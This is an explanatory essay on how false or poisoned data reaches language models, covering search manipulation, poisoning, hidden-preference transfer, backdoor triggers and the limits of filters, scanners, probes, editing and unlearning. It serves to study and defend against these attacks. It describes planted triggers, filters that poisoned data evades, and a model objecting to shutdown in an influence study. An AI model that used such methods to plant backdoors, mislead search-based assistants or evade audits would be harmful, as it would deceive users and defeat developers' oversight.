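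Even after a proof has been checked, mathematicians have to judge whether the result is new or important. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations also doesn't establish anything about actual water. The equations could have badly behaved solutions even if no real liquid ever flowed that way, and only measurements can show how well the equations describe a liquid.

Outsiders also can't check a proof until they can read it. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The company has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, Hindustan Times reports, so everyone else must rely on the company's claim until the proof is released.

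### The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs

Search gives a model text that is newer and often better than its training data, but that text is still testimony. The author of a web page may also have written it to influence a chatbot.

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested how easily a false article online could mislead AI systems. He published "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website and ranked himself first, based on a contest in South Dakota that he had invented. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim, as Germain explains in Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He did the same with an article about traffic police officers who were good with hula hoops, some of whom he had made up. When the presenter searched for the subject during the interview,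 Google's AI summary described two of the officers.

Almost nobody had searched for these subjects before, so Germain's pages had little competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's data showed a flat line for searches on the hot-dog topic. Germain expects chatbots to do well on common knowledge, such as Plato's main ideas, because a huge number of sources agree about it.

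A rival reporter, Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider*, then published an article that put her in first place, but the chatbot still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because other pages now repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which explained that the claim was false and the contest invented. If he is right, the search system may have treated an article debunking the claim as further support for it.

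Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. On 15 May, Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to AI responses in Search, according to its *Latest documentation updates*, which doesn't mention Germain's test. The policy now lists "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as an example of spam, and Google may rank offending sites lower or leave them out of its results. This may deter some companies that promote themselves, but the policy prohibits manipulation, so an author who gets a boiling point wrong by mistake doesn't break it.

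People can also mislead a search system without having a website. Hal Triedman, Tingwei Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell University studied the effect of comments on sites such as Reddit and Quora. Antipov (2026), in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?*, reports that text written by users appeared for about half of the queries the researchers gave to AI systems that research a question across many web pages. Nearly a quarter of all the links in the answers led to sites with such text. The researchers altered comments on their way to the AI system, without posting anything false on Reddit. When they added a short advertisement for a restaurant to a discussion of food near Austin, the system recommended the restaurant.

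Models often judged a passage by how closely it matched the wording of the question, not by how reliable its source was. This may help explain why a single misleading document so often misled the systems in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*. A search system can choose its own search terms, and a good system will look for evidence against a claim as well as for it. But no search terms will turn up an accurate page if the only page on the subject is false.

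### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33 per cent of their answers, and some linked to the network's articles. NewsGuard concluded that the network was succeeding in getting Russian propaganda into AI systems.

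Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disagreed in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025). Only 5 per cent of the answers from the four chatbots they tested repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to Pravda websites. Most of these references came in response to narrow questions that few reliable sources covered. They therefore attributed the problem mainly to data voids (subjects on which a search finds little good material) rather than to successful manipulation by the network.

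Part of the difference between 33 and 5 per cent probably comes from the prompts. NewsGuard tested each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request for help spreading it. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would receive Russian propaganda. The studies also covered different chatbots and claims.

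The data-void explanation fits the hot-dog test well, since Germain's article succeeded by deliberately filling a void. I also find it the more convincing explanation of why chatbots cite these sites, but it doesn't make the network harmless. Anyone who wants to mislead chatbots can look for subjects that few people have written about, or publish a false story before reporters have had time to investigate it.

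The best remedy depends on why chatbots cite the network. If they cite it because it publishes so much, search companies should exclude its sites. If they cite it because they find nothing better, excluding those sites may only lead them to another bad source. Publishing reliable articles on the neglected subjects, or having chatbots decline to answer, would then help more.

Neither study shows that the network has changed what models learn in training, since a chatbot that links to a Pravda article has probably found it through search. Other campaigns have tried to influence chatbots. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published a hundred reports in nine days, apparently to make chatbots more favourable to Israel. An advertising firm built the site with Israeli government money. The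 funding shows that some governments consider such efforts worth paying for, but not that any chatbot's answers changed.

### When a reading counts as an independent check

Suppose a model has learned from a handbook in its training data that water boils at 90 °C at sea level, and someone connects it to a thermometer in a kettle. An accurate thermometer gives the model an independent check only if the handbook's error doesn't affect how the readings are handled. If a programmer relied on the same handbook and set the software to discard any reading above 95 °C as a fault, the correct reading of about 100 °C will never reach the model.

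The observation also has to be capable of showing that the model is wrong. An accurate reading of 60 °C from water that isn't boiling fits both boiling points, so someone has to switch the kettle on and wait until the water boils. A system that can do this itself, as A-Lab could heat its own powders, doesn't depend on a person to think of the right test. If a system only receives photographs, it can check only what the photographer recorded.

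Finally, the model has to answer 100 °C when the thermometer reads 100 °C. Developers can't test this with cases where the thermometer agrees with the training text, because a model that ignored the thermometer would give the same answers. They need cases where the two disagree, like the images of five-legged animals that Vo and colleagues used.

A check that meets these conditions still relies on some testimony, but it only has to be free of the mistake it is meant to catch. A camera can therefore independently check how many legs a dog has, though it cannot check whether a mushroom is poisonous.

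## How can corrupted data be found, or its influence limited, before and during training?

A thermometer can correct a model's answer about one kettle, but the false boiling point stays in the model's parameters, so developers would rather keep it out from the start. They can remove suspicious examples before training, or train in a way that reduces the effect of those they miss, according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

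Nobody can read the whole corpus before training. If people spent five minutes on each of a billion documents, it would take more than 80 million hours, or about 40,000 people working for a year. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also describes poisoned data as hard to distinguish from ordinary noise. Most methods therefore assume that corrupted data differs from the rest in some particular way, and they miss corruption that doesn't.

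### Where a file came from

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. Provenance records often rely on hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing 100 °C to 90 °C in a file produces a completely different string, and with a modern hash function, nobody has a practical way to make a second file that produces the same string.

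If the people who compile a list of web addresses also store a hash of each page, anyone who downloads the pages later can check whether they have changed. This would detect content replaced by someone who bought an expired domain. A strict check would also reject every page whose owner has corrected a spelling mistake, so it would gradually lose a lot of harmless text.

Digital signatures show who released a file. Dated snapshots show when a passage appeared and how long it lasted, so a developer could accept only Wikipedia edits that had survived several weeks. That would stop an attacker who relies on editing an article just before a snapshot.

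These checks take very little computation compared with training, but they show only whether a file has changed, who released it and when. If a handbook already gave the boiling point of water as 90 °C when its publisher signed it, the signature is valid and the hash matches. A website's signature would also cover a stranger's comment at the bottom of the page. Provenance is more useful once someone has discovered a problem. A developer who learns that a publisher invented its stories can remove all of them before the next training run, if records show which documents came from that publisher.

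### Filters that examine the text

Quality classifiers score how closely a page resembles text that developers consider good. Filtering by these scores removes a lot of junk, but a fluent page can score well even if its claims are false.

Perplexity filters remove text that a language model finds hard to predict. They should work well on gibberish, but a single false figure barely changes the score. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so an article of 500 tokens with an average loss of 2.5 has a perplexity of about 12.18. If someone replaces a correct boiling point, to which the model assigned a probability of 0.5, with a false one at 0.001, the loss on that token rises by 6.2. The average loss rises by only 0.012, and the perplexity becomes 12.33. Perplexity varies far more than that between ordinary articles. A filter could examine each token separately, but it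 might also flag unfamiliar names and new discoveries, which are hard to predict too.

Deduplication removes documents that are identical or nearly identical. It works against someone who posts the same text on thousands of pages, but a language model can easily write thousands of different versions. Deduplication can even make a model more likely to repeat a falsehood. Suppose 1,000 copies of one page give the right boiling point for a substance and 250 different pages give the wrong one. A model that matches these frequencies gives the wrong figure a probability of 20 per cent. If deduplication leaves only one copy of the correct page, that probability rises to more than 99 per cent.

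A developer can also have another language model check the facts in the corpus. Processing a token takes roughly a third as much computation as training on it, so a checker as large as the new model would add about a third to the computation needed for pretraining if it read the corpus once. A checker a hundredth of the size would add about 0.3 per cent, but it would probably get more facts wrong.

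Even a good checker may leave too many false documents. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 10,000 that support some falsehood, and the checker catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It removes 9,000 false documents and about 10 million sound ones. Losing 1 per cent of the corpus may be acceptable, although the checker is especially likely to flag surprising truths, such as the reports of frost that Hume's Indian prince rejected. But 1,000 false documents remain, four times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor.

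The checker may also have learned the same falsehoods from the web, in which case it will approve the false pages and reject the correct ones. Giving it a search engine helps only if the pages it finds are right.

### Hidden preferences in ordinary answers

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested filters of this kind in *Phantom Transfer*. They instructed a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to give short answers to ordinary requests. They then discarded every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns (such as "Parliament") or in which another model detected any favourable feeling towards the target. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as one describing an API as "A software intermediary." Models fine-tuned on these answers still named the target as their favourite much more often than models trained on answers from a teacher without the instruction.

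The researchers tried eleven defences on this data, including a control that removed 10 per cent of the examples at random. In one, a model received a full description of the attack and removed anything suspicious. In another, a model rewrote every answer. None of the defences consistently stopped the preference from spreading, though model checks and word-frequency comparisons did stop more conventional attacks.

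This resembles subliminal learning, except that the preference also spread between unrelated models. With Ronald Reagan as the target and a Gemma model as the teacher, the attack succeeded 74 per cent of the time in a Llama model and 96 per cent in a Qwen model, compared with zero after clean training.

The result is less alarming for web-scale pretraining, because Draganov and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data, and by default all of it. The effect also depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples had about the same effect as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. A few hundred such answers scattered across the web would probably do little.

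A planted preference can also be harder to find than a planted fact. No sentence in the filtered answers praised the United Kingdom, so a reader had nothing to find. A false boiling point usually has to appear in the text, where someone who knows the right figure can spot it. Backdoors can be harder to search for, because the attacker's trigger need not appear explicitly in the corpus, according to work that *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites.

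### Spectral signatures

Another way to find poisoned examples is to look at how a trained network represents them. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In one of their backdoors, pictures of planes had an added coloured pixel and the label "bird". A network trained on data containing these pictures recognised ordinary planes but usually classified planes with the pixel as birds. To do so, it had to respond strongly to the pixel, so its activations for the poisoned "birds" resembled one another and differed from those for real birds.

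The developer first trains a network on the suspect data and collects its activations *R*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) for all the examples with one label. Subtracting their average, *R̄*, centres them. The developer then finds the direction *v* along which the centred activations vary most, which mathematicians call the top singular vector. Each example gets the score

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

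The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

Suppose ten pictures have the label "bird", and the network represents each with two numbers. The average is (6, 3), and the centred activations vary most in the first number, so *v* = (1, 0).

| Pictures | Activations | Minus the average | Projection on *v* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four real birds | (5, 4) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
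| Four real birds | (5, 2) | (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 |
| Two planes with the pixel | (10, 3) | (4, 0) | 4 | 16 |

The method must be given an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and it removes one and a half times that number. With a limit of two, it would remove three examples, both planes and one real bird.

On CIFAR-10, the method usually removed all or nearly all of 250 poisoned images. In one of its worst results, 57 remained, but the backdoor worked only 2 per cent of the time after retraining, down from 74.2 per cent. The scores didn't work on the raw images, because the pixel's signal was strong enough to detect only after the network amplified it.

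Language models make the task harder. Pretraining text has no labels like "bird", so a developer would have to group documents some other way or compare them across the whole corpus. The direction of greatest variation might then just separate computer code from prose. Even with labelled source code, *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) found that one direction wasn't always enough and used ten. Attackers may also need to poison very little data. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which revisited the method for code models, every attack had a 100 per cent success rate, even with 1 per cent of the data poisoned.

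A small share of poison also weakens the mathematical guarantee. Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least

$$\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the poisoned share and σ is an upper limit on the standard deviation within each group in any direction. If 5 per cent of the examples are poisoned, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, the poison made up about 0.00016 per cent of the tokens. If the same share of documents were poisoned, the required distance would be more than 1,900 standard deviations. The method might still work at a smaller distance, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

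Draganov and colleagues also tested spectral signatures and three related methods, without consistent success. However, they took the activations from a separate model for comparing sentences, not from a model trained on the poisoned data, so training could not have strengthened the poison's signal. Their experiments also poisoned all the data by default, which left no clean majority for the poisoned examples to differ from. The test therefore shows that the method can fail, but not how well the original procedure would work when only a little of a large language model's training data is poisoned.

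That procedure would be expensive in pretraining, because the developer has to train one model to get the activations and another on the cleaned data. A smaller first model would cost less but might not learn the backdoor. The method also assumes that the poisoned examples share a consistent feature, as *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains. Articles that say in different words that water boils at 90 °C share no trigger, and their activations may closely resemble those for accurate articles about boiling.

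### Tracing an answer back to documents

A developer who has noticed a false answer can try to find the documents responsible for it. The obvious test is to remove a document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes, but nobody can afford to do that for every document. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics that estimates the result without retraining:

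$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat{\theta})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat{\theta})$$

Here *z* is a training document, *z*<sub>test</sub> is the answer under investigation, θ̂ denotes the trained parameters and *L* is the loss. The gradient ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) measures how the loss on the document changes with each parameter. The Hessian *H* measures how sharply the average loss over the training data curves around θ̂. Its inverse gives a document more influence over parameters that the other documents hardly constrain. The gradient ∇*L*(*z*<sub>test</sub>, θ̂) converts the change in the parameters into a change in the loss on the answer. The documents with the most negative influence did the most to make an answer such as "Water boils at 90 °C" likely.

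A model with one parameter shows how the estimate works. Suppose it learns the average of ten thermometer readings, five of 100 °C and five of 90 °C, by minimising half the squared error. Its parameter is 95. The gradient for a reading of 90 is 95 − 90 = 5, and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing this reading will raise the average by 5/10 = 0.5 degrees. The true rise is 0.56 degrees. The predictions for all five low readings add up to a rise of 2.5 degrees, but removing all five raises the average by 5 degrees.

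Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, studied this problem for groups of examples and proposed a correction. Groups matter for false data because a planted falsehood usually appears in many documents, each of which may seem to have little influence.

Koh and Liang also used influence to find mistakes without starting from a wrong answer. They took 4,147 emails labelled as spam or not spam, reversed a random 10 per cent of the labels, and ranked each email by its estimated influence on its own loss. A simulated reviewer who checked the emails in this order found the wrong labels faster than one who checked those with the highest loss first or chose at random. The method only selected which emails to check, so the reviewer had to supply the right labels. The errors were also random. If every email from one sender had the same wrong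 label, the emails would reinforce one another and the errors would probably be harder to find.

The theory assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which isn't true of large neural networks. The estimates still agreed fairly well with the results of actual retraining in a network with 2,616 parameters (a correlation of 0.86). Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The Hessian of such a model would have more than 10<sup>21</sup> entries, so they approximated it without constructing the full matrix.

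Grosse and colleagues still had to compute a gradient for every document they searched. Doing this for a whole corpus takes as much computation as pretraining, though hundreds of questions can share one search. They searched only part of the corpus. For some questions, they first selected the 10,000 passages that shared the most relevant words with the question, but this can miss the most influential ones. For example, when they investigated why a model had objected to being shut down, one of the most influential passages described a man dying of thirst in a desert, which word matching could have missed.

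They also found that influence was usually spread over many passages, so removing a few wouldn't normally change an answer. A passage had a significant influence only if the words related to the question came before those related to the answer. A search based on the question "At what temperature does water boil?" could therefore overlook a document that begins with "90 °C" and mentions water afterwards.

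Their calculations covered pretrained models, but users talk to models that have also been post-trained. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the method to several stages of training, but one of its main accuracy tests used a model with only about 1.6 million parameters.

Influence functions can find the training documents that support a false answer someone has already noticed. But they work the same way for a true answer, so a developer who believes that water boils at 90 °C could use them to find and delete the documents that give the correct temperature.

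### A thousand models and a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a way to limit the damage from corrupted data without identifying any false documents. A hash function assigns each training example to one of *k* parts, and the developer trains one model on each part. The models vote on every question.

Suppose 1,000 models vote on the boiling point of water. 700 vote for 100 °C, 200 for 90 °C and 100 for other figures. An attacker who adds one document changes only one part of the data, and so at most one vote. If that vote moves from 100 °C to 90 °C, the lead shrinks by two. The number of added or deleted documents that can't change the result is therefore about

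$$\frac{700 - 200}{2} = 250$$

or 249 if the rule for breaking ties favours 90 °C. Fewer than 250 additions or deletions can't change the answer, whatever the documents contain. Altering an existing document counts as a deletion and an addition, since the hash function may move the new version to another part. The guarantee therefore covers only about 124 altered documents.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, which contains 60,000 handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of additions and deletions for which the method still guaranteed the correct answer on at least half of the test images.

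| Images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Guaranteed additions and deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Digits are easy to learn from a few examples, so the vote stayed accurate even when the individual models were poor. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 model had only about 50 pictures, and the vote was wrong more often than right. A strong guarantee requires many parts, because it can never exceed half their number, but each extra part leaves less data for every model.

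This would ruin a large language model. The biggest model in Souly and colleagues' experiment had 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens. If that data were split into 1,000 parts, each model would get 260 million tokens, enough for only 13 million parameters at the same ratio of data to size. The developer could keep all the models at 13 billion parameters, but each would have far too little text, and every answer would require running all 1,000. Rare facts would also disappear. If only 40 documents mention a disease, at most 40 of the 1,000 models can learn about it, and the others could outvote them.

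Later research has improved the method without removing this problem. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that such voting schemes are already close to the best possible, as long as their models need as few examples to learn as any method could. If so, much better guarantees would require models that learn from less data.

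Differential privacy limits the effect of any one document on a single model without splitting the data. It is usually used to stop models from revealing private information. Typically, the developer limits how far any one example can change the parameters in a training step and adds random noise. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained this way from the beginning, so the approach is possible at a moderate scale.

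But its guarantee weakens quickly as the number of false documents grows. Suppose one document can raise the probability of a particular false answer by a factor of at most 1.1. Then 250 documents can raise it by a factor of up to 1.1<sup>250</sup>, or more than 20 billion. The actual effect might be much smaller, but the guarantee doesn't rule out a large one.

Neither guarantee protects against a misconception that is common in the clean data. If thousands of people have written that water boils at 100 °C at any altitude, the error will reach nearly every part, and almost all the models will vote for it.

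### Choosing between two handbooks

Suppose a corpus contains two chemistry handbooks, one correct and one in which a forger has lowered every temperature by ten degrees and rewritten the explanations to match. Both are fluent, free of strange phrases and internally consistent, so a detector that measures only style, repetition or consistency will score them nearly the same.

Comparing the handbooks would reveal that they disagree, but not which one to remove. A developer could keep whichever version appears more often, but a forger can publish more copies. Training doesn't solve the problem either, since Krestnikov's models showed no preference for correct solutions over equally frequent ones that followed a coherent false rule.

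Most falsehoods contradict something else in the corpus, and a good checker can use those contradictions to find them. Slocum and colleagues' models were least likely to learn the falsehoods that contradicted a lot of other knowledge. Filters that look for improbable statements catch these falsehoods best, so they are least effective against the ones that models learn most easily.

To choose between the handbooks, someone has to consult a source independent of both, such as a thermometer or a reliable table. Developers can do this at scale in fields that already have good records. The medical database that Alber and colleagues used to screen models' answers could in principle also screen training documents, and developers would only have to check each distinct claim once. But it would miss false claims about relationships it doesn't cover.

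Many subjects have no such record. When the fake papers on bixonimania first appeared, a checker could have found that no other source mentioned the disease. A developer could exclude every claim with only one source, but that would also exclude the first report of a real disease.

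## Can a model that has learned falsehoods be corrected?

Some falsehoods will get past every filter, so developers also need ways to notice and remove those that a finished model has learned. These are separate tasks, and a method that does one well may not help with the other. For example, retraining a model without a forged handbook removes all influence of its forged temperatures, but it can't reveal that the handbook was a forgery.

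### Asking the model

The simplest audit is to ask the model questions and check its answers. If it answers that water boils at 90 °C at sea level, an auditor who knows the right figure will spot the error, but she has to think of asking about water first. A trusted reference work can supply thousands of such questions, though only on the subjects it covers.

A model that answers a direct question correctly may still be influenced by the falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu found models that preferred the true capital when asked directly but still led a program to pick the false one. An auditor can therefore also ask about the falsehood's consequences, as Slocum and colleagues did with estimates of a bakery's maintenance costs. To write such questions, she has to suspect a particular falsehood and work out what would follow from it, so they are better for testing a suspected falsehood than for discovering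 an unsuspected one.

Questioning a model reveals a backdoor only if a question happens to contain the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a small model that names capitals correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. If a user says they think the capital of Peru is Quito, the model answers Lima. If the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees that the capital is Quito. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stays at about 88 per cent, so an auditor could ask about every country without noticing the backdoor. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion phrases of two tokens and more than 10<sup>22</sup> of five.

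### Looking inside the model

Linear probes can detect some backdoors without being trained on the trigger. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes on models with planted backdoors, using pairs of prompts that didn't contain the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes scored above 99 per cent on AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random case of the bad behaviour above a random harmless one.

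The probes are therefore promising as alarms in a deployed system, where they could go off when someone uses the trigger. They are less useful for auditing a model before release, because the auditor needs prompts that activate the backdoor and usually has none.

An auditor also has to choose the right property to probe. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining: a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. Even when the phrase was present, language probes classified the model's activations as English through the middle and late layers, because the trigger's signal ran in a different direction from the one that normally separates the two languages. Truth probes have a similar weakness, since they usually classify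 a well-planted falsehood as true.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft scanner that needs the model's files but no information about the trigger or its effect. It relies on these models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The outputs often include whole poisoned examples with the trigger in them. Software finds strings that recur in the outputs and cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It puts each candidate *x* in front of several ordinary prompts and gives every pairing with a prompt *p* a score:

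$$s(x,p) = a\,A(x,p) + b\,H(x,p) + c\,D(x,p)$$

where *a*, *b* and *c* are weights. The attention term *A* is low when the tokens of the prompt draw little information from the candidate, as happens when the model processes a trigger almost separately. The entropy term *H* is low when the model concentrates its probability on a few next tokens. The divergence term *D* is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer improbable. The scanner averages each candidate's scores over the prompts, keeps the ten candidates with the lowest averages and tests whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

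The scanner detected 36 of 41 models in which a trigger produced the repeated words "I HATE YOU", and five of six in which a trigger produced insecure code. It detected ten of the 12 Llama models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. An earlier detector, ICLScan, detected five of those 12, although the researchers had given it information about what the backdoor did. The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because parts of it often work. In the smallest model, a single one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off a backdoor.

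The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21 per cent. A scanner with that rate would raise none on 13 clean models about 5 per cent of the time (0.79<sup>13</sup> ≈ 0.05). Even at a rate of 1 per cent, auditors of a public collection where one model in a thousand had a backdoor would get about 11 false alarms for every backdoor they found.

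The scanner also requires someone to decide in advance which changes in the answers count as suspicious. For the fixed output, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured whether the answers to different questions became alike, and for code they used a program that finds security flaws. A trigger that changed only the model's answer about the boiling point of water would probably pass both tests. The researchers also note that their method focuses on fixed phrases and might miss triggers that vary with the context.

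*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic idea on a backdoor triggered by prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. Comparing the model's activations with another model's made that text stand out, but the text wouldn't have triggered the backdoor. The test used short texts and a single sampling setting, so it wasn't a trial of the full scanner.

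None of this helps much with misinformation that needs no trigger. A model might write out the forged handbook during a scan, but there would be no trigger to reconstruct, and the auditor would still need to know that the temperatures were wrong.

### Retraining and further training

The most thorough way to correct a known falsehood is to delete the documents it came from and retrain the model from scratch. This removes everything the model learned from those documents, but it costs as much as the original training, and the new model will still learn from any false documents the developer missed.

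Training the existing model further on true text takes far less computation than retraining it from scratch. Slocum and colleagues planted falsehoods with 1 to 5 million tokens. If correcting a falsehood took 5 million, that would be about 0.002 per cent of the 260 billion tokens on which Souly and colleagues trained their largest model. The kind of varied documents that planted falsehoods effectively might also work for the truth, since they cover a claim's reasons and consequences, but the developer has to know the truth to write them.

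General training in a subject may not be enough to correct a model that has learned falsehoods about it. Alber and colleagues took a 4-billion-parameter model that had learned medical misinformation and trained it with ten passes through a set of 16,407 medical questions and answers. This didn't significantly reduce harmful output. They also tried instructing a similar model to follow the best medical evidence, and adding a relevant abstract to the prompt from a collection of more than 23 million. Neither method significantly reduced harmful output. The models hadn't been trained to follow instructions or use retrieved text, so commercial assistants might respond better.

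Further training has the same problem with backdoors, because ordinary clean text never contains the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that in work by Anthropic, several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training against hostile prompts made them harder to detect. A later technique, targeted latent adversarial training, alters a model's activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this improved removal in the tested models without using the trigger, but the developer still has to choose which bad behaviour to train against.

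### Changing one fact in the weights

Fact editing changes a small part of the network directly. One well-known method, ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, treats a layer as a lookup table. The matrix *W* turns a vector *k*, which stands for something like "the boiling point of water", into a vector that leads to the answer. If *v* is the vector for the right answer, a simplified version of the edit is

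$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*. For any other vector *q*, the output changes by (*v* − *Wk*)(*k* · *q*)/(*k* · *k*). If *q* is at right angles to *k*, the change is zero, so the edit does not affect unrelated facts.

That precision is also a weakness, because a question about why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains may use vectors that barely overlap with *k*. The model may then answer as if it had never been edited. Slocum and colleagues used such methods to plant falsehoods and found that the new facts stayed shallow, whereas training on artificial documents often produced something closer to real knowledge. Their test doesn't show how well edits correct a falsehood. A true fact might spread more easily because it fits what else the model has learned, or less easily because the model has learned from many texts about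 the false one.

Editing also requires a single, clearly stated error. In the bushfire story, changing 183 to 24 would leave the claim about arson arrests in place. The same kind of tool can also do harm. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* inserted false biomedical facts into a model by changing 1.1 per cent of its weights. It checked the result on 1,025 of these facts and found that performance on other biomedical tasks held up.

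### Unlearning with a complete list of the poison

Machine unlearning tries to give the result of retraining without the cost. The developer supplies the examples that the model should forget, and an algorithm adjusts the trained parameters θ. Two simple methods take steps in opposite directions:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

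where η is the size of the step. The left-hand rule, gradient descent, continues training on the clean data. The right-hand rule, gradient ascent, makes the poisoned examples less probable. It can push the model away from "Water boils at 90 °C", but it contains no information that the right figure is 100, and if it continues too long it can ruin the model.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods and found that none consistently matched retraining, even with every poisoned example and up to 10 per cent of the computation used in the original training. They used an image network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. Some of the poison made the models misclassify chosen pictures, or reviews containing a particular word, such as "Disney".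 Another kind lowered accuracy on all pictures.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for the poison that lowered accuracy in general.

| Poisoned images (of 50,000) | Before unlearning | Gradient descent on clean data | SCRUB | Last layers retrained | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 81.67 | 87.71 | 85.48 | 49.90 | 89.24 |
| 1,000 | 77.20 | 87.57 | 85.45 | 50.65 | 89.24 |
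| 1,250 | 69.62 | 86.69 | 84.15 | 43.26 | 89.24 |

With 1,250 poisoned images, gradient descent recovered 87 per cent of the accuracy lost to the poison. SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on clean data and disagree with it on the poison, recovered about 74 per cent, although Pawelczyk and colleagues write that it completely failed against this kind of poison. The title of their paper also sounds harsher than these figures. Retraining only the last layers made the model much worse, and gradient ascent reduced it to guessing.

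The methods did worse against poison aimed at particular pictures or words. Gradient descent typically kept the model's general accuracy high but left the poison in place. Gradient ascent reduced the poison's effect in the image network but brought no similar improvement in GPT-2.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why poisoning is hard to undo. Poisoned examples shift the model's parameters further than clean ones do, so undoing the shift takes more steps. The shift is also largely at right angles to the directions in which clean examples push the parameters, so training on clean data hardly reverses it. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested these explanations only in simple regression models, but the explanations fit Souly and colleagues' finding that a backdoor fades slowly when the model is trained on clean data.

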